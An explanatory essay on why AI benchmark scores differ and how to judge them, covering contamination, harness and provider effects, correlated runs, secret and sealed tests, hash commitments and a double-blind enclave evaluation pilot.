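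GPT-5.2 Pro's result is "no evidence of over-fitting", as Epoch AI said, but it isn't evidence against over-fitting either. The gap is the sum of any inflation, the difference in difficulty and luck. If the held-out problems were 40 points easier for the model and access to the answers added eight points, the gap would still be −32. All four comparisons predate the corrections of June 2026, when Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. A correct solution is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so if more of the faulty problems were among the 28 that OpenAI had, this alone could explain the Tier 4 gap.

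Choosing the held-out problems at random would have avoided this. If Epoch AI had done so before giving OpenAI anything, differences between the parts in difficulty and in errors would also be due to chance, and the standard error would cover them. Epoch AI didn't mention a random draw when it explained the arrangement. A random draw wouldn't make the comparison more precise, though. Even with half of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 held out, the range would be about 11 or 12 points either way, and with 28 and 20 problems in Tier 4 it is 28 points either way.

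Without a random draw, Epoch AI can check whether the two parts differ in difficulty by testing a model from another developer that never had the answers. If that model also scored ten points higher on the 237 problems, a difference in difficulty would be the likely explanation. The corrections provide another check, because a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the answers would have given the faulty ones and lost marks when Epoch AI corrected them. All the scores rose instead, which is evidence against wholesale memorisation. Comparing the old and new answers problem by problem would be a stronger test.

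Tier 4 is no longer useful for judging whether the newest models have seen the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores close to 100% on it, and a model with a score that high can hardly do much better on one part than on the other.

### When search counts as contamination

GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model appeared to have used a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. It isn't clear whether the model got it from a search or from its training data. Making the test newer or more secret wouldn't have helped, because the preprint had been public for more than a decade before the benchmark existed.

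Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath, reasoning that the problems aren't public and that looking up papers is within the rules. This seems right to me as a scoring rule, but one has to be careful about what to conclude from a score obtained with search.

A sensible check is whether the search would also help with a question that isn't in any benchmark. A page listing the lease company's questions and answers fails this check because it helps only with those 200 questions. The text of the tenancy statute passes, since a tenant's adviser would look it up too.

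On MedQA, Valyu, another research agent that Wang and colleagues tested, opened no pages with leaked answers, perhaps because it appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that database, it found the answers to 78% of the questions. A doctor would also search PubMed, but her clinical question would seldom have come from an article there. Valyu's PubMedQA score is therefore reasonable evidence that it can find papers, but poor evidence that it can weigh conflicting ones.

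The preprint passes the test, since a mathematician working on the same problem could have used it. The solution is therefore evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro can solve research problems with the help of existing literature. It is much weaker evidence that the model can do weeks of an expert's original work, because much of that work was already in the preprint. A developer that wants to claim the model can do such original work should report scores with and without search and publish the list of pages the model opened. Even then, the list would not show whether the model remembered the preprint from training.

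## Counting independent runs and comparing them

Suppose five groups test the lease company's model and all report about 82%. Their agreement is not strong confirmation of the score, because all five downloaded the company's harness and so share its scoring error. The harness marks an answer right if the correct date appears anywhere in it, so a model that lists three possible dates and refuses to choose gets full credit whenever one of them is correct.

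Extra runs add evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. The correction for questions that share a lease also applies to runs. If the errors of any two of k runs have correlation r, the k runs give as much evidence as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent runs. This is the effective number of runs. For five runs with r = 0.6, it is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5.

| Runs | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
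|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The effective number of runs can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between runs. Two independent runs therefore give more information than any number of runs with a correlation of 0.6.

A correlation that high is realistic. In GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, the total variance was 0.109, of which 0.068 came from differences between problems. Labs that run the same problems share that part, so r is about 0.62 for a claim about problems of this kind in general, even if the labs share nothing else. If the claim is only about those 48 problems, r depends on what else the labs share.

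Nobody publishes r for a set of benchmark runs, so readers have to judge it by whether the runs share people, a harness, access to the model or funding. Different people are less likely to make the same mistakes, and a harness written from scratch probably won't contain the same bug. Using different servers keeps one faulty service from spoiling every score, but this is rarely possible with closed models, because their developers control where they run. A group that relies on the developer's money may check an embarrassing score for mistakes more carefully than a flattering one.

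*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Under this standard, an evaluator must be free of undue influence from both the developer and whoever supplies the computers. It must also be able to repeat its tests and keep testing over the years.

Evaluators can meet some of these conditions and miss others. xAI paid Epoch AI to run its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4, so the payment evidently didn't secure a flattering result. But its access to the model was unreliable. Requests to xAI's servers failed on 8 of the 48 problems, which Epoch AI generally had to mark wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, but it could have solved as many as nine if the servers had worked.

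### Why two labs get different scores

Epoch AI has measured how much several of these choices matter. It began with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions for which the harness does little more than ask the question and read the letter given as the answer. Four widely used testing libraries word the prompt differently and set the temperature at 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

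The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents that range as an effect of the settings. But Epoch AI found the differences were not statistically significant, and got a similar spread without changing the settings. It also reports that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs. On a simple test like this, chance alone can explain a gap of a few points between two labs.

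The harness affects scores much more when the model has to use tools that the harness supplies. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15.

An outside group can sometimes match a developer's score by using the developer's harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 by running it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. The GPT-5.4 models scored lower with a harness that offered only a command line. The matching scores are good evidence that OpenAI reported accurately, but they add little evidence about how well the model works in other software. OpenAI and CAIS also ran the same benchmark, in which more than a quarter of the tasks turned out to be broken.

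Epoch AI found the widest score gaps between companies that serve the same open-weight model. When it ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through many providers, the model scored around 80% on two of them and below 40% on two others, according to The Decoder. Some providers refused requests when busy, returned empty or truncated answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. For gpt-oss, one provider never received the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so its scores at low, medium and high effort were the same.

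Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It doesn't normally do this for its published scores, so a careful evaluator would report smaller gaps. A customer of those providers would still have received the empty answers.

Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with older models such as Qwen3. They tend to fix the bugs responsible over time, so the first outside scores for a new open-weight model are the least reliable, and they appear when interest in the model is greatest. If three labs test the model in its first week through the same provider, their errors will be highly correlated.

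### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10% for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's own result for the released o3, published on 18 April 2025, was about 10%. Chance can't explain the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors, given 180 problems in the version OpenAI probably used and 290 in Epoch AI's.

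Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that had tested the December version of o3 on its own benchmarks, gave a fourth. According to BusinessGhana, the foundation said that the public o3 "is a different model" tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

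The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If Epoch AI's 290 problems included all 45 and o3 could solve none of the others, it would still have scored 15.5%, or 12% if ten of the 45 were the ones Epoch AI had since made public. It probably could also have solved some of the added problems, since it solved a quarter of the original 180.

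The evidence that computing explains the gap is stronger. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. If both of OpenAI's scores came from the same model and problems, as seems likely, they differed because of how much computing or how many attempts OpenAI allowed. That alone could explain the whole gap between OpenAI's higher score and Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also limited computing fairly strictly at the time. In November 2025 it increased its token budget tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models kept running out, so it probably gave o3 about 100,000.

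A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for o3-mini with Python, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python, so access to Python can't explain the gap. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI commented on the post that OpenAI had allowed far more reasoning time than users could get.

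| Explanation | Main evidence | Could it explain the gap alone? |
|---|---|---|
| More computing | OpenAI's own lower score; the similar gap for o3-mini | Yes |
| A different released model | Statements by ARC Prize and OpenAI | Possibly |
| A better harness | Epoch AI's suggestion; harness effects on other tests | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |
| Different problems | 180 in one version, 290 in the other | No |

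The effects of computing and of the change of model are hard to separate, because OpenAI made the released o3 cheaper to run. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised it for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, in The Decoder, reports that ARC Prize also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December version on ARC Prize's own reasoning tests. Neither Epoch AI's harness nor its choice of problems could have caused that drop.

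Epoch AI tested a different model with less computing than OpenAI used, so its 10% doesn't refute OpenAI's 25.2%. A customer choosing a model in April 2025 needed the 10% figure, while OpenAI's score was more useful to someone forecasting what models would do once computing got cheaper. But nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced that score, and OpenAI never released the version that achieved it.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

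ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the semi-private set, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize obtained both, using different harnesses.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets a model keep notes from one move to the next, but the model has to select what to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep working from it.

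| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures come from different rows. At the same effort setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. With the Standard harness, Astra presumably used much of its effort to work out again what it had already worked out on earlier moves.

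OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and Codex do neither.

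ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between developers. It now publishes both kinds of score with labels. The 62.7% is the score to use when comparing Astra with another company's model. Even then, the shared harness may handicap some models more than others, since a model trained to rely on its past reasoning loses more than one that is good at taking notes. The 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do on such games in software built for it, but it isn't evidence that Astra would beat a rival that was also run with its developer's preferred settings.

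Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. The gap between those two scores is 92 points, but it is 55 points when both models are run on the Standard harness.

OpenAI's figures also changed around the time of the launch. According to Fortune (2026), a draft of the launch post gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live version gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's results, 98.6% is the adapter's score at maximum effort and 99.9% is its score at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best of the six runs. The post's score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on another benchmark changed from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. These figures match 36, 32 and 34 problems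 out of 41, so the benchmark is probably FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between draft and final version were normal, but the changes to Fable 5.1's score came after publication. Anyone who copies a score from a launch post should note the date and check the score again later.

### When nobody reruns the test

Harnesses also change over time. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, test environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified. It retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its default graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade, because old and new scores don't measure the same thing.

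Suppose the lease company's 2025 model scored 70% with its old harness and its 2026 model scores 82% with a new one. The company claims an improvement of 12 points. If it runs the 2025 model again with the new harness and gets 76%, half of that improvement came from the harness. Once the company has withdrawn the old model, nobody can make this comparison. Testers could instead run a third model with both harnesses and subtract the difference between its scores, but this works only if the new harness helps every model equally. When GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking were tested with a different harness, their scores changed by different amounts.

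When Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath token budget tenfold, it reran only a selection of recent, strong models, so weaker and older ones kept scores from the smaller budget. The difference in budgets probably exaggerates progress a little, though not by much if the older models seldom reached the old limit.

If evaluators run a benchmark only once, any mistakes in that run stay in the score. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath soon after its release, server errors on 21 of the 290 problems (7%) counted as wrong answers, and the model scored 10%. Epoch AI had similar errors with another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they were gone when it reran that version on the updated benchmark.

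Popular benchmarks can also go a long time between full reruns. Willison (2026) says in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the official SWE-bench leaderboard is seldom updated. He welcomed a new run of the current models because the scores didn't come from the labs that built them.

Some differences in setup are harmless. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. On the official leaderboard, leaving those out would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

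### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have run the same tests together to find out why their results differ. Their network, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published three joint exercises. In the first, published under the network's old name (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The benchmarks included GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

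| Test | US | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 96.4% | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.4% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the GSM8K gap to differences in how they extracted answers and limited answer length. Singapore's score of 89.9% was believable, so nobody would have suspected a fault from it alone. The SQuAD2.0 gap came from deliberate choices about the prompt. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. Those scores don't need correcting, but each should be reported with a description of its prompt.

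After the institutes had debugged their code together, their runs were no longer fully independent. They also looked for bugs only because their scores disagreed. If all three had made the same mistake, their scores would have agreed from the start and they probably wouldn't have looked.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, one on leaks and fraud and one on cybersecurity.

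In the strand on leaks and fraud, participants tested two models in nine languages on about 1,500 tasks. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked those judgements in each language. The AI judges disagreed with the people in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. Runs by different labs are therefore not fully independent if they use the same AI judge, because they share its leniency.

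In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open-weight models on two benchmarks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and most changes to the settings made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and uncertainty fell little after five attempts, according to the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

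This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that harnesses matter a great deal, because the institutes kept most of the harness fixed, while Epoch AI replaced all of it. When the institutes took away a tool, the models usually worked around the loss, for example by running ordinary system commands from within Python. UK AISI also acknowledges that the exercise had limited statistical power because it covered only two models and a few variations. Faults in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

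UK AISI's summary and the full report differ on the effect of temperature. In the summary, model F got worse as the temperature rose and model E was largely unaffected, while in the full report model E got worse and model F was less sensitive. Somebody probably swapped the labels, so anyone choosing settings based on this result should check the data first.

The number of countries in a joint exercise is a poor guide to the number of independent runs. Adan and colleagues examined the role of every institute and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models, while others translated tasks, wrote new ones or checked answers. Kenya contributed tasks on fraud and impersonation to the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes divided up the settings to save work, so they had few results to compare beyond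 the shared baseline.

Singapore and South Korea have since continued with a smaller joint test of data leaks in 12 routine office tasks, which they report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Two institutes that each run the models would provide more evidence about reproducibility than nine that divide the work.

### Whether rankings hold up better than scores

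Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and he has studied why they have driven progress anyway.

One possible explanation is that a flawed test can still put the better method first. In 2012 a neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning. Researchers could act on that result without knowing whether the network would score the same on other pictures.

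Several of the disagreements above fit this explanation. Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, but Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness and, as far as the available scores allow a comparison, with OpenAI's preferred settings too. Correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings similar. In the joint cybersecurity test, model E solved 67.5% of tasks on one benchmark and 10.5% on the other, but beat model F on both.

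A ranking stays the same after a change in setup if all the models' scores move by about the same amount, or if they were already far apart. If a new harness adds 15 points to Kimi K2 Thinking's score and 11 to GPT-5's, GPT-5 loses any lead of less than four points. A bad provider can lower one open-weight model's score by 40 points without affecting its rivals' scores. Model E's lead over model F depended on a generous token limit. Model F solved tasks faster and had passed 50% on the easier benchmark by 125,000 tokens, so a tight limit would probably have put it ahead.

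OpenAI and Epoch AI both reported a higher FrontierMath score for o3-mini than for o3, OpenAI by 32% to 25% and Epoch AI by 11% to 10%. But Epoch AI's one-point gap on 290 problems could easily be due to chance. Rankings are therefore least reliable for closely matched models, such as the leading models of one generation, which are usually the ones that buyers are choosing between.

Some decisions also depend on the score itself. A housing charity can use a reliable ranking to pick the best of five models, but the ranking doesn't show whether that model gives tenants the wrong date too often.

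## Checking a private test without publishing it

Keeping the lease benchmark secret stops developers from training on it, but also stops a tenancy lawyer from finding mistakes in its answer key. Researchers disagree about which matters more.

Supporters of fully open tests argue that they let anybody find errors, rerun the models and build on the work, while hidden items favour whoever has privileged access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new items. Supporters of closed tests reply that a model can memorise nearly anything it has seen, so a score on a public test may not mean much. Truong and colleagues cite an informal check by Horace He, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

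The case for secrecy also draws on economic theory. Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied an employer who doesn't reveal which of two sets of weights will decide a worker's reward. A worker who dislikes risk then has to put effort into everything, and secrecy can work better than any open scheme if the worker knows more than the employer about his own strengths. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know whether the lease test will favour notice periods or subletting has to prepare its model for both. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on their assumptions, and that openness helps when people respond to a known test by really improving.

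They think an owner should keep a test's content private but publish its design. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the design matters. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Suppose models A and B each solve half of all questions of some kind, and a test contains only those that A got wrong. B will score about 50% and A close to zero, though they are equally good. Readers can allow for this without seeing any of the questions if they know how the organisers chose them.

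Truong and colleagues compare five tests:

| Test | Questions and answers | Design | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Secret | Public, with studies of what scores predict | Relies on supervised exams and on people's limited memory |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret | Public protocols, few details of the tasks | Outsiders rely on NIST's neutrality |
| SEAL, leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI | Secret | General method and broad categories public | Scale AI also supplies training data to developers |
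| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors | Public | Developers can tune models to the known scoring rule |
| HELM, Stanford University's collection of tests | Public, apart from some medical items | Public | Models can train on it |

The College Board, which owns the SAT, publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades in different demographic groups. The lease company could likewise check whether models with higher scores give real tenants fewer wrong dates, and publish the result without revealing any test questions.

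Among AI tests, NIST's face recognition tests come closest to this. NIST reports how often each vendor's program wrongly matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. It tests one-to-one checks separately from searches of a large collection, and has published an analysis of demographic bias. A government buyer can learn a lot from these results without seeing a photograph. But face recognition is unusually easy to test because whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, while the answer to a question such as the last day for giving notice can be disputed.

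Truong and colleagues are less convincing about scoring rules. They want owners to publish how they derive scores, but after discussing Chatbot Arena they conclude that owners should hide the rules for combining and reporting results. If LMArena had hidden those rules, outsiders would have found it much harder to work out how testing 27 versions of a model could inflate its rating. Hiding the marking rule would also conceal faults like a harness that rejects "28/12/2025".

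### Sealed exams and community testing

Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" that keeps its test secret only until it is over. Organisers collect tasks through an open call and keep even the types of task secret. Developers must commit to one version of their model before scoring starts. The organisers run every model on the same harness, then publish the tasks and scoring code. If they find a scoring bug, they disclose it and rerun every model.

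This would stop a developer from entering 27 versions and announcing only the best result. The tenancy lawyer could also read the answer key, but only after the scores were out. However, each exam works only once, so somebody has to write a new one every time. A small exam may also favour models that happen to suit the tasks the organisers chose.

With a closed model, the organisers still have to trust the developer to keep the same version running. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to see whether the answers change, and giving scores from closed models a lower grade of assurance. Repeated questions might expose a change during the exam, but not a developer that used a special version throughout. Cruz and Aji haven't yet run a pilot, so nobody knows how many developers would agree to enter.

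Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype, PeerBench, that spreads the work among many people. Contributors write private tests and run them on registered models. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. Tests leave the pool as new ones arrive, and PeerBench then publishes them along with the models' answers. The plan is for contributors and reviewers to put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat. A test's weight in the final scores is

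max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

where quality is the average rating and reputation belongs to the contributor. The highest possible weight is 2. A contributor with a reputation of 200 whose test averages −0.5 still gets a weight of 0.25, so a trusted contributor's bad test counts a little.

I worry more about the rule for reviewers, which ties their reputation to how closely their ratings follow the consensus. A reviewer who alone notices a wrong answer key will disagree with the others and lose reputation, even though FrontierMath needed such a reviewer. Publishing retired tests at least gives other people a chance to show later that she was right.

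PeerBench also reuses a test until it is retired, so a developer's new model may face questions that its previous model already answered on the same servers. Wohnig and colleagues admit this and say the fairest method would be to test all models at once on new questions, then discard those questions. They chose faster results for the prototype because developers would otherwise have to wait for the next round.

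### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize already uses a compromise, dividing its tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize tests leading models on a semi-private set and keeps a third set, which very few people can see, for a prize competition. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider to agree not to retain the semi-private tasks. The foundation accepts that some may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

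Outsiders can't tell whether a provider keeps that promise. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that even the evaluator can. They also point out that developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw, so evaluators have little power to demand proof.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier and models should score higher on them. In ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private games are easier, so a leak would raise the already higher score and widen the gap.

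ARC Prize accepts a new score for an outside researcher's solution only if its scores on the public and semi-private sets differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The three-point limit is very strict. If each set had 100 tasks and a solution could solve about half of such tasks, its two scores would differ by more than three points about two times in three by chance alone. The true figure is probably lower because ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets.

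Allowing a 15-point gap between the public and semi-private scores is lenient. Suppose an honest solution would score 40% on the public games and 50% on the semi-private ones. If its author tuned it to the public games until it scored 64% on them, it would still pass, because the gap would be 14 points. This does limited harm, because the 50% on unseen games would still be genuine.

ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so readers can't see how much a second run would differ. It limits each run to $10,000, but the limit can't be absolute, because by ARC Prize's own figures both headline runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost well over that.

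Three academics review ARC Prize's policy and methods, but they don't check every result. Its donors, which it lists publicly, include AI companies. It says donors get no special access to the hidden tasks and can't delay a result. Board members and staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. If ARC Prize tests a model before release, it publishes the score within 30 days of the release. This rule doesn't cover versions that a developer tests and then drops.

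Outsiders can read the harness code and settings, check models' answers on the public tasks and watch recordings of ARC-AGI-3 games. They can't confirm that the model ARC Prize tested is the one customers get. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer could recognise a test more easily, because it runs the servers and usually knows who is testing. Outsiders can partly check for this by running the public tasks again from an ordinary customer's account and comparing the scores.

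### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

An owner can prove that it didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint.

Suppose the lease company wants to commit to the answer 28 December before it tests any models. It writes the date as 2812 and puts a secret random number, 4173, in front, which makes 41,732,812. Its toy hash function divides this number by 997 and keeps the remainder, 386. The company publishes 386 and runs its tests. Afterwards it reveals 4173 and 2812, and anyone can repeat the division.

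If the company changed the answer key to 31 December because a favoured client's model gave that answer, the number would become 41,733,112 and the remainder would become 686, so everyone would see that the remainder didn't match.

The secret number stops developers from guessing the answer by calculating the remainder for every date in the year and seeing which ones give the published result. Cruz and Aji get the same protection by hashing an encrypted file.

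A remainder is much too weak for real use. Because 41,633,112 also leaves 386, the company could falsely claim that its secret number had always been 4163 and its original answer 31 December. With a proper hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the test is the one the owner committed to. The owner could publish fingerprints for ten tests and later reveal only the one on which its client did best, so readers have reason to ask about any fingerprint whose test it never revealed. The owner could also have shown the client the questions beforehand or misreported the answers.

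Wohnig and colleagues deal with misreporting by recording the models' answers as well. A public random draw then decides which items reviewers may inspect while the test is still in use. If a contributor misreported 10 of 200 answers and reviewers checked 20, they would catch at least one misreported answer about 66% of the time. Reviewers see the items only as images they can't copy, but one of them could still type out a question.

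### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google and four partners announced a test in which the developer couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and nobody had given them to a model before. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

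The model ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything it holds in memory. Even the company that owns the computer shouldn't be able to read it. The method goes as follows:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed list of the hashes of the software it is running. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for checking it.
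3. Each party compares these hashes with those of the software it has agreed to trust.
4. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator its prompts, both encrypted. Each also submits the code it wants to run, and nothing runs until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on.

Attestation identifies the program running in the enclave by its hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what the program does. Reproducible builds are meant to solve this. The programmers publish their source code and ensure that everyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can then search the source for code that copies prompts to the developer. If the developer ran a different program, the hashes wouldn't match, and one honest person compiling the published code would be enough to detect it.

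If a developer does not want to show all its code, the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

If all of this works, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the prompts or fake the result, and an outsider would have to extract the secrets from the chip. In the pilot, however, Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and Trask and colleagues list three further weaknesses. Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds because these need private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

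In principle, Google could have leaked the prompts through the uninspected code, or had its services approve a false attestation, without a chip manufacturer's help. There is no sign that it did, and AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code. But the pilot protected Google's model from the evaluators better than it protected the prompts from Google. Using another company's cloud and an outside verification service would remove much of the problem. The technical report gives these qualifications, but Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states flatly that Google cannot see the prompts.

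That report is also the participants' own account. Of its 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation and four list AVERI. It gives no score for the model, so it is evidence that the method can be carried out, but not evidence of whether Gemini is safe.

The announcement calls the model "frontier class", but Flash Lite is a small, cheap member of a model family from 2025, and it ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many linked chips, a setup they haven't tried. Still, this is progress since 2024, when OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK's institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial used only public material, testing GPT-2, then five years old, on five rows from a biology dataset.

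Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to using an enclave. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) found that an enclave added about 1% to the time the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took per question. They also tried secure multi-party computation, in which two computers work on encrypted data and neither party has to trust a chip manufacturer, but it took about 230 times as long. For 5,153 questions, it would need almost 18 hours instead of under five minutes, and the computers would exchange about 199 terabytes of data. This method also requires the evaluator to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret.

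Trask and colleagues found that the slow part was people's work on legal agreements and code review. Withholding information from the developer can also make problems harder to find. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying, after METR audited one of its models, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes disagreed about GSM8K, they shared their code and logs and found that the harness was cutting off the model's answers. That fault would be harder to notice in a double-blind test.

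### NIST's tests on blind data

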